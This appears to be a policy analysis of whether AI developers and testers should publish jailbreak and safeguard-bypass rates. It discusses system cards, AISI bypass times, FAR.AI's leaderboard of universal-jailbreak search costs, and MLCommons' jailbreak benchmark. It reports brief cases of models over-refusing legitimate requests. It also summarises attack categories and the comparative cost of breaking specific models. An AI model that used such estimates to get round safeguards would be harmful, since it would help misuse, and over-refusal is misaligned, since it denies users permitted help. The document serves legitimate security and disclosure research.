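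Safeguard results have the same gap. OpenAI's leadership judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for a public launch, but the safeguards section of the card doesn't specify a maximum acceptable bypass rate. Without one, readers can see whether bypass rates rose or fell, but they have to take the developer's word that the level is acceptable. Announcing a threshold before testing would also make it harder for a developer to relax it after a disappointing result.

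I expect developers to resist a fixed limit on bypass rates, with some reason. The rate depends so heavily on the choice of prompts that a developer could meet the limit by using an easy test. A limit on something more stable, such as the number of hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak, would be harder to game.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI measured how long experts needed to bypass a system's safeguards. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems, and according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* it had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. The report also has the best evidence that safeguards are improving: the time experts needed rose roughly fortyfold, from ten minutes to more than seven hours, between two systems released six months apart.

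Both tests concerned biological misuse, and in both the expert looked for a single method that would make the model comply with most of the requests it had been trained to refuse. The two methods worked about equally well, but the expert used an already public weakness against the first system and needed a new jailbreak for the second.

That makes the fortyfold figure rather fragile. If the first developer had blocked that one public technique and the expert had then needed an hour to find another, the increase would have been sevenfold. Each system was also timed only once, so nobody can tell how much the result would vary with a different expert or better luck. I don't doubt that the safeguards improved, since a system that yields to a well-known trick is clearly worse than one that doesn't, but the size of the improvement is much less certain.

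AISI cautions that biology is one of the best-defended areas, and that some recent systems could still be bypassed with basic, widely available techniques. It adds that even within one kind of misuse, models sometimes answered a harmful request without a jailbreak. It also notes that the comparison measured whether the model complied, and a compliant answer can be wrong or too technical for a novice to use. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

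AISI's times for Fable 5 in 2026 are newer, but they don't extend the trend, because they concerned hacking and not biology.

AISI argues that delay is valuable, even though seven hours may not sound like much protection against someone planning a weapon. The cost of building a model with any given ability has historically fallen fast, so sooner or later a dangerous ability will be available from some poorly protected system. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay this, and governments can use the time to prepare. On this view, a safeguard can be worthwhile even though experts always break it, provided it keeps most people out for long enough.

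### Results with and without the safeguards

A bypass rate measures how often safeguards fail, but not how much damage a failure could do. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should therefore publish results for the model both with and without its safeguards, and that either set of results alone can mislead. They found that leading developers rarely tested both versions.

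Anthropic's 2026 card shows why results with and without safeguards both matter. With the safeguards off, Fable 5.1 built working attacks on an old version of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials, though the test left out some of the browser's normal defences. With the safeguards on, the classifiers caught the tasks in every hacking evaluation Anthropic ran and rerouted them to Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives the public no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does. Readers who saw only the first result would think Anthropic had released a hacking tool to everyone, while those who saw only the second wouldn't know how much depends on the classifiers.

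The third case, and the most important for misuse, is a protected model facing someone who is trying to get past the protection. The classifiers in those evaluations faced only undisguised hacking tasks. In OpenAI's standard test on severe biological harm, GPT-5.6 Sol gave safe responses to 94.3% of requests, but it refused only 10.3% of attack prompts on the same subject. Both numbers are for the model without its classifiers, so neither is an estimate of what users could get from the product, but they show that good behaviour on plain requests is very weak evidence of resistance to attack.

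Safeguards can also distort tests of a model's abilities. If a model refuses half the questions in a biology exam, its score will be low whether or not it knows the answers. In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, under which developers should state which safeguards were active during a test and what the testers did to get around them, so that readers can judge whether a low score reflects missing knowledge or refusals. STREAM covers tests of dangerous abilities, so a developer could follow it in full and still publish nothing about how well its safeguards stand up to attackers.

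### Can outsiders check the claims?

Readers can check some of what developers report. With a detailed card, they can see whether the numbers agree with one another and with the summary at the front, as with Astra's refusals in biology. They can also notice results that the developer doesn't emphasise. On one set of biology attack prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%, while the older GPT-5.5 had refused 11.5%. OpenAI says the prompts targeted earlier models, which explains why both scores are low but doesn't obviously explain why the newer model did worse.

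Outsiders can't repeat the tests because the prompts are private. Even the independent findings mostly reach the public through the developer. OpenAI summarised SecureBio's work, and Anthropic judged the significance of Trajectory Labs' candidates. Simula said its comparison of system cards assessed the documents and did not directly evaluate the models. A card could be clear, complete and consistent even if the attack used in testing was weak.

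These documents also change after publication. OpenAI keeps a public log of edits to Astra's card. Within three weeks of launch, it had corrected the model's health scores after a configuration error and removed a chart from the alignment section to reduce confusion. Neither edit affected the jailbreak results, but because published figures can change, a public log is useful and anyone who quotes a figure should note the date.

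### Can customers and governments compare developers?

Readers can't use these cards to compare models from different developers, for the reasons in the table. AISI is better able to make that comparison because the same team attacks several companies' systems, but it wrote its trends report to show the general direction and says it did not intend to compare specific models or developers. It found that the time needed to bypass safeguards against the same kind of request could differ greatly between two recent systems. The report does not say which system was which, information that a hospital choosing between them would want.

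The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades named companies in its AI Safety Index. For the 2025 editions, staff gathered evidence on each company, and a panel of outside experts used it to assign letter grades. The grades reflect the experts' judgement of a company's safety work as a whole, including its governance and openness. They don't measure bypass rates, so a company with a good grade may have a model that is easy to jailbreak.

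A fair comparison would need the same attackers, effort and scoring for every system. Some of this already exists, since OpenAI and Anthropic both use ExploitBench. Anthropic uses it to measure what its model can do with the safeguards off, and OpenAI uses it to measure how much of its own model's ability remains after a jailbreak. If an outside firm spent the same number of hours on each model with its safeguards on and published the best ExploitBench score it could obtain, customers could compare the results. The scores would cover only one kind of harm at one point in time, and each developer would have to agree not to prepare specifically for the test.

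### Do weak results lead to better safeguards?

Safeguards on some leading systems have clearly improved. The time AISI needed to bypass them rose from minutes to hours. Astra refused 97.3% of the biology prompts, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It is much harder to show that publishing test results contributed to these improvements.

The Astra case is poor evidence that publication leads to improvement. OpenAI published those two rates together, in the card for the model in which the problem was already fixed, so public embarrassment over the low score can't have prompted the fix. OpenAI credits new training against automated attackers, which it could have done without publishing anything.

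AISI attributes the progress to extra layers of protection, such as Anthropic's classifiers, and to greater effort by companies to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. It does not mention publicity. AISI believes that the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much a developer invests in it. Much of AISI's own contribution was private, since it gave companies the details of its attacks but did not name the systems when it described them publicly. So the evidence supports testing and then fixing what the tests find. Publication might also persuade companies to invest more. I find this plausible, but none of these results demonstrates it.

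One weakness in Claude models has persisted even though Anthropic has reported it publicly. When someone asks about illegal drugs, the models tend to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical detail, often while trying to reduce harm. Anthropic named this as the main reason Fable 5.1's rate of harmless responses had fallen to 94.67%, below that of Opus 5, and said it had seen the same pattern in past releases. Three weeks later, it reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had also slipped slightly, again mainly on illegal substances. Three weeks is too short for criticism to change a model's training, and Anthropic says the instructions it gives the model on its own website largely correct the problem. But if publicity strongly influenced developers, one would hope to see its effect on a pattern that a company has described over several releases.

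Pressure to reduce false positives seems to work more directly. A researcher whose harmless question is blocked notices at once and can complain or change supplier. When a safeguard is too weak, only the people exploiting it notice. Publishing bypass rates could partly correct this imbalance, which seems to me a better argument for publishing them than the record of improvement so far.

In a more convincing test, a developer would publish bypass rates for some kinds of harm and keep others private, while doing the same amount of internal testing on each. If the published rates then fell faster, publication would be a likely cause. Developers already have the data for this comparison.

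### How accurate numbers can mislead

Astra's card reports two very different results for indirect attacks, which are hidden in what an agent reads. In OpenAI's automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of them, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Gray Swan's test, the chance that at least one attack would succeed within 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0%. The tests used different attacks, so the way of counting explains only part of the gap. A company could quote the first result to suggest that the problem was almost solved, or the second to seek funding for more work on it. The first result can also be presented in two ways, as a rise in resistance of less than four percentage points or as a fall in failures by a factor of about 18. Readers can see the difference between the tests because OpenAI published both.

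Unpublished tests are a bigger problem, because readers can't detect them by reading the published reports carefully. Suppose a safeguard is mediocre, and any given bug bounty has an even chance of finding a universal jailbreak in it. If a developer runs five independent bounties, there is about a 97% chance that at least one will find none. The developer could then publish only that result without saying anything false. There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic has done this, and both have published failures. But a reader can't rule it out unless the developer lists its planned tests in advance or lets an outsider see all the results.

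Developers sometimes drop a test for good reasons. OpenAI retired two of its older tests for hidden instructions because recent models all scored near the top, and Fable 5.1's classifiers now catch every example in Anthropic's test of harmful hacking requests. A test that every model passes is no longer useful for ranking them. But retiring it also ends the series of comparable results, leaving readers to rely on statements such as "comparably robust". Anthropic uses that phrase to compare Opus 5.5's hacking safeguards with Fable 5.1's, and Fable 5.1's with Fable 5's. Each comparison may be fair, but several declines in a row, each too small for the test to detect, could add up to a large one.

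A model trained on known jailbreaks will naturally do well against them, but perhaps not against new ones. OpenAI guarded against this by taking half the prompts in each of its fixed tests from an attacker that it had not used in training. The results table combines the two halves, so readers can only work out the lowest possible refusal rate for the unfamiliar prompts, which assumes that Astra refused every familiar one. If the halves are equal in size, Astra's overall rate of 98.2% on severe biological harm means that it refused at least 96.4% of the unfamiliar prompts. For hacking, where the overall rate was 91.5%, the minimum is 83%. That is reassuring for biology and somewhat less so for hacking. Publishing the halves separately would have required no extra work and given attackers very little information.

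Those unfamiliar prompts still came from attackers trying to beat older GPT models, while someone who studies Astra itself will look for its particular weaknesses. OpenAI also ran a more realistic test, using attackers that adjusted to Astra's answers over several turns and counting a success for Astra only if it withstood every attempt. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too.

GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5% of the hacking attack prompts, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones, so results on the attack prompts alone don't establish that Luna is better protected.

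The last difficulty is that the risk of lawsuits can discourage developers from creating test records at all. If someone uses a model to cause serious harm and the victims sue, their lawyers will ask for the developer's internal documents. A memo written before the release that describes the relevant bypass would be strong evidence that the company knew of the danger. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer fewer tests, vaguer reports, or conversations instead of memos. But companies also have a reason to test, because a company that never looked for weaknesses may seem negligent if its competitors all did. It is hard to tell from outside which incentive is stronger in practice, since the best evidence would be the records that were never written. A legal duty to keep test results would at least take that decision away from the company, which has the most to lose from them.

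## What an attacker could learn from a published rate

An attacker could learn from a system card or ranking that a bypass exists, which model is weakest, which type of harm is least protected against, which attack category works, how much effort to expect, or whether a fix is in place. Anyone with an account can also look for these answers by attacking the model, so publication helps an attacker only as far as it saves time or money or reduces risk compared with doing that. A ranking from July 2026 allows rough estimates of some of these savings.

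### The same attacks on four models

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same attacks against the leading models of four developers: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team assembled each attack from 67 building blocks, most of which came from published papers, code repositories and online forums. The blocks allow over 100 million valid combinations. A program drew 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500, choosing parts that tend to work in practice.

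The team compiled 360 harmful questions, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Half were technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, and half openly stated a harmful purpose. The team first tried each attack on eight questions per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the 72 questions in any one domain, even if it failed in the others.

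| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,000, if one exists | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The $58 and $278 figures are the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it produced. The search produced none for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so Timm and colleagues calculated a lower bound instead. They are 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak of this kind exists, someone searching the same way would spend at least $14,200 to find it.

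The average cost for a single domain can be even lower. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports $24 for hacking with Grok. An appendix to the full study estimates that a budget-conscious attacker would spend $206 to find a first jailbreak in the same case. This figure is higher because it discounts near-duplicates and attacks that barely work. By this measure, breaking Grok cost $102 to $206 and breaking Gemini cost $307 to $581 in four of the domains. Neither model had a universal jailbreak in biology, which is hard to reconcile with FAR.AI's statement in the announcement that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested."

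Scoring errors also weaken the biology result. An AI judge scored every answer, and people checked a sample of 600. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of safe answers as bypasses and missed 23.6% of real ones, including a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of the bypasses from an attack that worked on every biology question, the attack would score about 67% and fall short of the threshold. The zeros for Grok and Gemini in biology are therefore weaker evidence than they look, although the same study found ten universal biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3, the previous version. The errors are less of a concern for the two strong models, because people who checked 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models found no real bypasses.

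FAR.AI deliberately kept its attacks basic, leaving out methods that adapt to the target's replies. Those methods cost more to run and can work particularly well against strong safeguards. The $14,200 is therefore the price of one kind of search. AISI needed only a few hours to get single answers out of Fable 5. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave, gives an estimate of weeks for a determined expert to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

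The cost figures also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. For anyone else, they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would cost. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were correct. And since all 360 questions were harmful, the tests did not measure how often the strong safeguards block ordinary users. Gleave recalls that Fable 5 treated his question about how brewers ferment sake as a biology question and passed it to a weaker model.

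FAR.AI withheld much of what an attacker would most want. The public study describes the general kinds of building block and prints two shortened transcripts, but omits operational details of the successful attacks. Its chart of how much each block raised the success rate labels the blocks only by number. The team gave developers an unredacted version before publication and sent full transcripts to the companies whose models had failed. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request the unredacted version by giving their name, organisation and intended use.

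### Compared with simply trying

An attacker learns very little from the news that a bypass exists. AISI has broken every system it tested, so a sensible attacker already assumes there is one. A report that testers found no bypass may have more effect, because it could persuade someone not to try.

Knowing which type of harm a model is least protected against mainly helps attackers who don't care which harm they cause. Gleave points out that people who write ransomware are usually not the people who build bombs, which is why FAR.AI counts jailbreaks by domain. Someone set on a biological weapon gains nothing from learning that Grok will answer questions about explosives. Attackers could also find most of the pattern themselves with little effort, using random search. On Grok and Gemini, random and expert-guided attacks produced nearly the same ranking of strong and weak spots across models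 and domains (a correlation of 0.93), though the expert-guided attacks were much more effective at each weak spot.

Attackers can't easily estimate from their own attempts how much effort a jailbreak will take, because someone who has failed for three hours can't tell whether success is an hour or a month away. With FAR.AI's toolkit and published counts, they could work it out. If random attacks succeed independently, 46 of them give a 95% chance of at least one universal jailbreak on Grok, and 165 give the same chance on Gemini. An attacker who knows this will keep going after 30 failures on Grok, and after 100 will suspect that the developer has fixed something. Such figures can also deter attackers, since someone with a few hundred dollars has little reason to begin a search that would probably cost over $14,000.

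Attackers can usually check easily whether a public attack has been fixed. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor still worked unmodified, and that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. An attacker who had the old prompt could have sent it once and seen that it still worked. The report is far more useful to a company that is considering the model and would never have thought to try the prompt. Publishing that a serious *private* jailbreak remains open, however, would reveal to attackers that there is something to find, which they would not learn from a few failed attempts.

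### The value of knowing what works

Attack categories may help an attacker more than any other entry in a published table, because they narrow the search for a bypass. FAR.AI's two sets of attacks allow a rough estimate of how much this knowledge helps. The calculation is this reference's own and does not appear in the study.

Expert guidance raised the share of attacks that were universal jailbreaks from 6.3% to 77% on Grok and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini, compared with random attacks. To find one universal jailbreak, a random search would need about 16 attacks on average on Grok and 56 on Gemini. An expert would need one or two on Grok and just over two on Gemini. Knowing what works therefore made the search about 12 times shorter on Grok and 26 times shorter on Gemini.

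These large factors amount to small savings in money. An attacker with the toolkit can't save more than the full cost of a search, so the expert's knowledge is worth at most $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini.

It could be worth far more on a strong model. If it shortened a $14,200 search by the same factors, the cost would fall to about $1,200 or $550, which many more people could afford. The study found no evidence that it would, since all 500 expert-guided attacks failed on Fable 5 and on GPT-5.6 Sol. But the red-teamer had not tailored those attacks to any model. A table of the categories that had succeeded against Fable 5 would give an attacker better information than the red-teamer had, and FAR.AI's results can't show how much that would save.

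A published category name would probably help an attacker less than the expert's knowledge did on the weak models, so the factors of 12 and 26 are probably too high for it. The expert knew which building blocks to use, which to leave out and how to fit them together, while a category only gives an attacker a place to start looking. Gleave says that most of the techniques would not work alone.

Every attack in the experiment has a core part that carries the harmful request. FAR.AI spread both sets of attacks about evenly over 23 such cores, so the expert's whole advantage came from choosing what to add to them. However, if a publisher named the most effective core, an attacker would gain an advantage that the expert was not allowed to use.

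### When a safeguard breaks for $58

A published ranking of models saves attackers the effort they would have wasted on stronger models before trying a weak one. Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok costs about $58 with or without the ranking. Suppose an attacker tries the four models in random order and abandons each of the two strong ones after spending $300. Half the time they start with a weak model and waste nothing. A third of the time they waste $300, and a sixth of the time $600, for an average of $200.

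A published rate may help attackers more by sparing them failed attempts than by saving them money. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes an attacker who tries one model after another until they give up, attract enough attention for security staff to catch them, or find a model they can break. A ranking lets them skip the failed attempts that Anthropic or OpenAI might have noticed. How much protection this removes is uncertain. Gleave considers account bans weak for now, because resellers make it cheap to get another account.

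The ranking's larger effect may be to steer attackers away from models with strong safeguards. That benefits those models' developers but may not help the public. An attacker who would have tried Fable 5, failed and stopped is more dangerous after reading that Grok is easier to break. One who would have kept going until they broke Fable 5 may do less damage with Grok, but only if Grok is worse at their task. That difference could be small among four leading models. Steering attackers is more clearly useful when the model with weaker safeguards is also much less capable.

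Rankings also go out of date. By November 2026, Google had released Gemini 4 Neon, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported a 5.7% chance that a single attempt on chemical weapons would break it, compared with 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan publishes such rates for 54 models and keeps the test questions private. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) added another ranking on 1 December, which includes a test of whether models refuse under common attack techniques. An attacker looking for weak models can now check several sources, so each new ranking adds less.

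### When secrecy works

Computer security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish weaknesses. Programmers like to say that there is "no security through obscurity", while the military view is that "loose lips sink ships". *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) reconciles the two by separating how much disclosure helps attackers from how much it helps defenders, either of which can be large or small.

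| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrets | Information sharing |

The holder of the information should publish it in the open-source case and keep it secret in the military one. Where disclosure would help both attackers and defenders a lot, the holder should tell only the defenders, as when the FBI and the CIA exchange intelligence. FAR.AI published the rates it found and shared the attacks with a vetted group.

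How much disclosure helps attackers depends largely on how often they can attack. Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), an early draft of the theory, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but the next one walks around it and can tell everybody else where it is. Secrecy fails similarly for firewalls and mass-market software, which attackers can probe repeatedly with little effort. A defender can regain some of the advantage by filling in old pits and digging new ones between attacks.

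A chatbot's safeguards are more like mass-market software than a military base, because attackers can send many prompts, see which ones fail and compare notes. Gleave cites Cambridge research which found that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models. If 16 random attempts are enough to break a safeguard, keeping its bypass rate secret can't protect much. If searching for a bypass costs over $14,000, the developer has time to change the classifiers or ban the account before the attacker has learned enough. Secrecy is therefore most useful to the developers with the strongest safeguards.

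Swire makes an exception for surveillance because a trespasser who walks past a hidden camera learns nothing, unlike one who falls into a pit. Similarly, attackers can see when a classifier blocks an answer and can estimate its bypass rate by trying, but they can't easily measure the share of jailbreaks that offline monitoring misses. Someone who has just obtained a forbidden answer can't tell whether a reviewer will find it the next day. Publishing the miss rate for offline monitoring would therefore help attackers more than publishing an equally precise bypass rate for a classifier.

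All this depends on judging correctly how much attackers learn from their attempts. In *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, the security specialist Adam Shostack objected that this is harder to estimate than Swire allows, and that a defender who underestimates it will make bad decisions. Swire replied that it is often hard, but that there is less reason for secrecy if attackers need only good-enough information and can work out the rest by repeated attempts. His argument fits Grok and Gemini well but Fable 5 poorly, since FAR.AI's attackers found nothing that worked in 1,500 attempts.

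Whoever judges whether publishing a rate would help attackers may have an interest in the answer. Swire expected companies with monopoly power to hide more about their systems than is good for society. A developer has something like a monopoly over its internal test results, and will find it easy to believe that publishing a bad result would help criminals.

### Whether defenders can act on the news

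Publication helps defenders only if someone can act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined this problem for AI research after OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. Critics of the delay borrowed their arguments from software security, where publishing a flaw often leads to a quick patch. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that the comparison could fail because AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which are much harder to change than code. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases.

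The first questions in their framework are whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they have the skill to use it. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. For safeguard results, who falls in this zone depends on how much detail is published. A ranking of models takes no skill to use, so it mainly helps beginners who would otherwise have picked the wrong model. Naming an attack category helps people who can build a working attack from a hint. Publishing a working prompt helps nearly everyone except the few experts who could have written it.

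On the defenders' side, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a good fix exists and how hard it is to spread. Fixes for jailbreaks of hosted models are easier to spread than fixes for most of their examples, because the developer controls the system and can protect every user with one change. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that defences against each class already exist.

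Open-weight models are closer to another of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples, the master-key lock. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master-key systems. The developer of an open-weight model similarly has no complete remedy for copies people have already downloaded. But Gleave says that FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model, so attackers would learn little from a published bypass rate that they couldn't quickly discover themselves.

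Even on a hosted model, blocking one attack may barely improve security. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* describes the security researcher Ross Anderson's argument that a large number of rare flaws favours the attacker, who needs to find only one, while the defender has to find them all. Grok was in a worse position because its flaws were common. When 385 of 500 attacks succeed, blocking one still leaves 384. The rate alone is enough to show a developer in that position that it needs new layers of defence.

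It is less clear that defenders need the results to be *public*. FAR.AI had already given the developers its unredacted findings, so they learned nothing new about the attacks from publication. Users of a hosted model also don't have to install a patch. Swire argues that disclosure does more good when many third parties must act and there is no way to inform only the friendly ones. Neither condition holds for repairing the safeguards.

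But private reports don't always lead to repairs. Gleave says that when FAR.AI reports what it considers a serious universal jailbreak, some developers reply, "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap", while others treat a similar finding as a top priority. When a developer won't act, defense is left to its customers and governments. Swire's conditions for disclosure do hold for them, because they are numerous and many have no private channel to the testers. They need the model's name and bypass rate, but not the attack, to choose another supplier or demand a fix.

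Evidence from software suggests that releasing an attack is more dangerous than publishing its success rate. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on software flaws after full and limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the flaw was reported. The closest equivalent for AI models would be publishing a method or a working prompt. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of publishing only a rate.

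Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that publishing a particular table does no harm because attackers can find a similar one elsewhere. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. For rankings of hosted models, that decision could well be to publish, since even all the rankings together save an attacker little money on a model that can be broken for $58. A table of the attack categories that work against a strong model could save an attacker thousands of dollars, and it would be bad for the field to publish such tables even if one tester had already done so.

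## How finely to break down the published numbers

A tester who tries eleven attacks on eight systems across eleven types of harm gets 968 bypass rates. Publishing all of them would show both customers and attackers exactly where each system is weak. Neither group would learn much from a single average. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds standard tests for AI, faced this choice in October 2026 and explained its decision in unusual detail.

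### The Resilience Gap

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight systems, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and three smaller models. They chose the systems mainly by number of downloads. They started with 264 plainly worded harmful requests, called seeds, 24 for each of eleven types of harm. They sent each seed as written, then reworked it using known jailbreak methods and sent it again. Each test consisted of one message and one reply, and an ensemble of AI judges marked the replies.

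The headline measure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safe-answer rate without attack − safe-answer rate under attack

Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the safe-answer rate fell from 88.92% to 81.35%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The breakdown by type of harm is much more varied:

| Type of harm | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
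| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven types | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The systems were best at refusing plain requests about violent crime and weapons, and attacks weakened them most on those same subjects. Someone who saw only the overall gap would miss this.

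The gap measures how much protection an attack removes, not how safe a system is. A system that goes from 1% unsafe answers to 11% has a larger gap than one that goes from 40% to 45%, but is still far safer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues don't know why. The systems may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the reworked requests, or the judges may have misread the answers.

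The overall average hides a large difference between small and large systems. The three smaller systems had an average gap of about 21 points. If all eight systems count equally, the five larger ones must have averaged about -0.5 points, so the published average of 7.57 is far from both groups' averages. Eight systems are too few to conclude much about model size in general.

### What MLCommons publishes and what it withholds

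MLCommons names the eight systems and gives each an overall grade and a Resilience Gap. It publishes rates for each type of harm and each attack category, but pools them across all eight systems. Role-play and template attacks, for example, produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for four other categories. Readers can't tell which systems were most vulnerable to role-play, or which gave the most help with weapons.

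The consortium also withholds the reworked prompts, the code and the list of attacks in each category. It publishes the marking rules and the judges' error rates, but withholds the judges' identities and instructions because a developer could train a model to score well with those judges. Authorised auditors and researchers can ask to see the withheld material.

Version 1.0 is more open than the previous version in that it names the systems tested. In the previous version, *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) tested 39 unnamed text systems and labelled the attacks only by number. They expected version 1.0 to describe how well broad families of attack worked on specific systems, but it still pools the attack results.

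The first of MLCommons's three main reasons for withholding detail is that nobody can withdraw a published result, so MLCommons treats every release as permanent. A tester who publishes too little can add more later.

The second is that decisions about what to release should be based on the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm. For each type of harm, MLCommons considered how severe, widespread and reversible the damage could be, whether the content has any lawful use, and how sophisticated the likely attackers are. It also considered whether attackers mainly lack information or materials. Weapons did poorly on these criteria because the damage could be catastrophic and a lack of specialist knowledge is one of the main obstacles for attackers.

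These criteria suit prompts and answers better than they suit bypass rates. A working prompt may give an attacker some of the chemistry or biology they lack, while a bypass rate of 30% can only direct them to a system that might help. That is still a reason for caution, but a weaker one. A full worst-case analysis would also count the harm from keeping a government or a customer ignorant of a dangerous weakness.

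The third reason is accuracy. A member organisation suggested that MLCommons publish results this sensitive only with margins of error. MLCommons adopted the condition for every type of harm, but version 1.0 can't meet it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives similar general advice, telling evaluators to report uncertainty and to withhold details that could enable misuse. Together, these requirements make fine breakdowns hard, since the most sensitive figures are often the least certain.

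### Seven answers among eight systems

The accuracy argument is the strongest of the three, and the published numbers support it. Eight systems each answered 24 plain requests about weapons, so the published rate of 3.65% corresponds to seven unsafe answers out of 192. Ranking eight named systems on seven unsafe answers would mostly reflect luck. A system with no unsafe answers in 24 could still have a true rate of up to about 12%, at 95% confidence.

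MLCommons has more answers for the attacked condition because it reworked each seed request in several ways, but all the weapons prompts come from the same 24 seed requests. If a system is weak on two of them, it may fail on many versions of those two, and the larger number of answers would make the result look more certain than it is.

The judges are a bigger problem. Maple and colleagues compared them with human markers and found that the judges passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. The usual correction for judge error fails here because judges with those error rates would report at least 37.9% of answers as unsafe in any large batch, but they reported only 18.65% under attack. They must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe answers in the benchmark than in the human-marked sample, and nobody can work out the benchmark rate from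 the published figures.

MLCommons argues that its grades are more reliable than the rates because each grade compares a system with a reference system marked by the same judges, which cancels some of the shared error. It concedes that the errors may differ between systems and between attacks. This would be a particular problem when comparing two systems on weapons alone, since the judges might mark one system's style of answer much more accurately than the other's.

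Wrong figures may also go uncorrected for a long time. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for AI models and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. If MLCommons published a wrong weapons figure for a named system, there would probably be no second figure to compare it with.

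The named totals also have problems. One attack used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B to write its prompts, and Qwen was also one of the systems under test, so Qwen's Resilience Gap may be too large. MLCommons noticed the overlap only after running the test. It kept the result, explained the overlap and calculated that leaving out the attack wouldn't change Qwen's grade. That seems a fair way to handle an error in a broad grade, but it would be much less satisfactory for a figure that singled out one company as the worst on child abuse.

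### Weapons and child sexual exploitation

MLCommons's two most sensitive types of harm are weapons and child sexual exploitation. It expects never to publish weapons results in finer detail than a rate pooled across all the systems in a benchmark, but it expects to publish each system's rate for child sexual exploitation once it can supply the margins of error.

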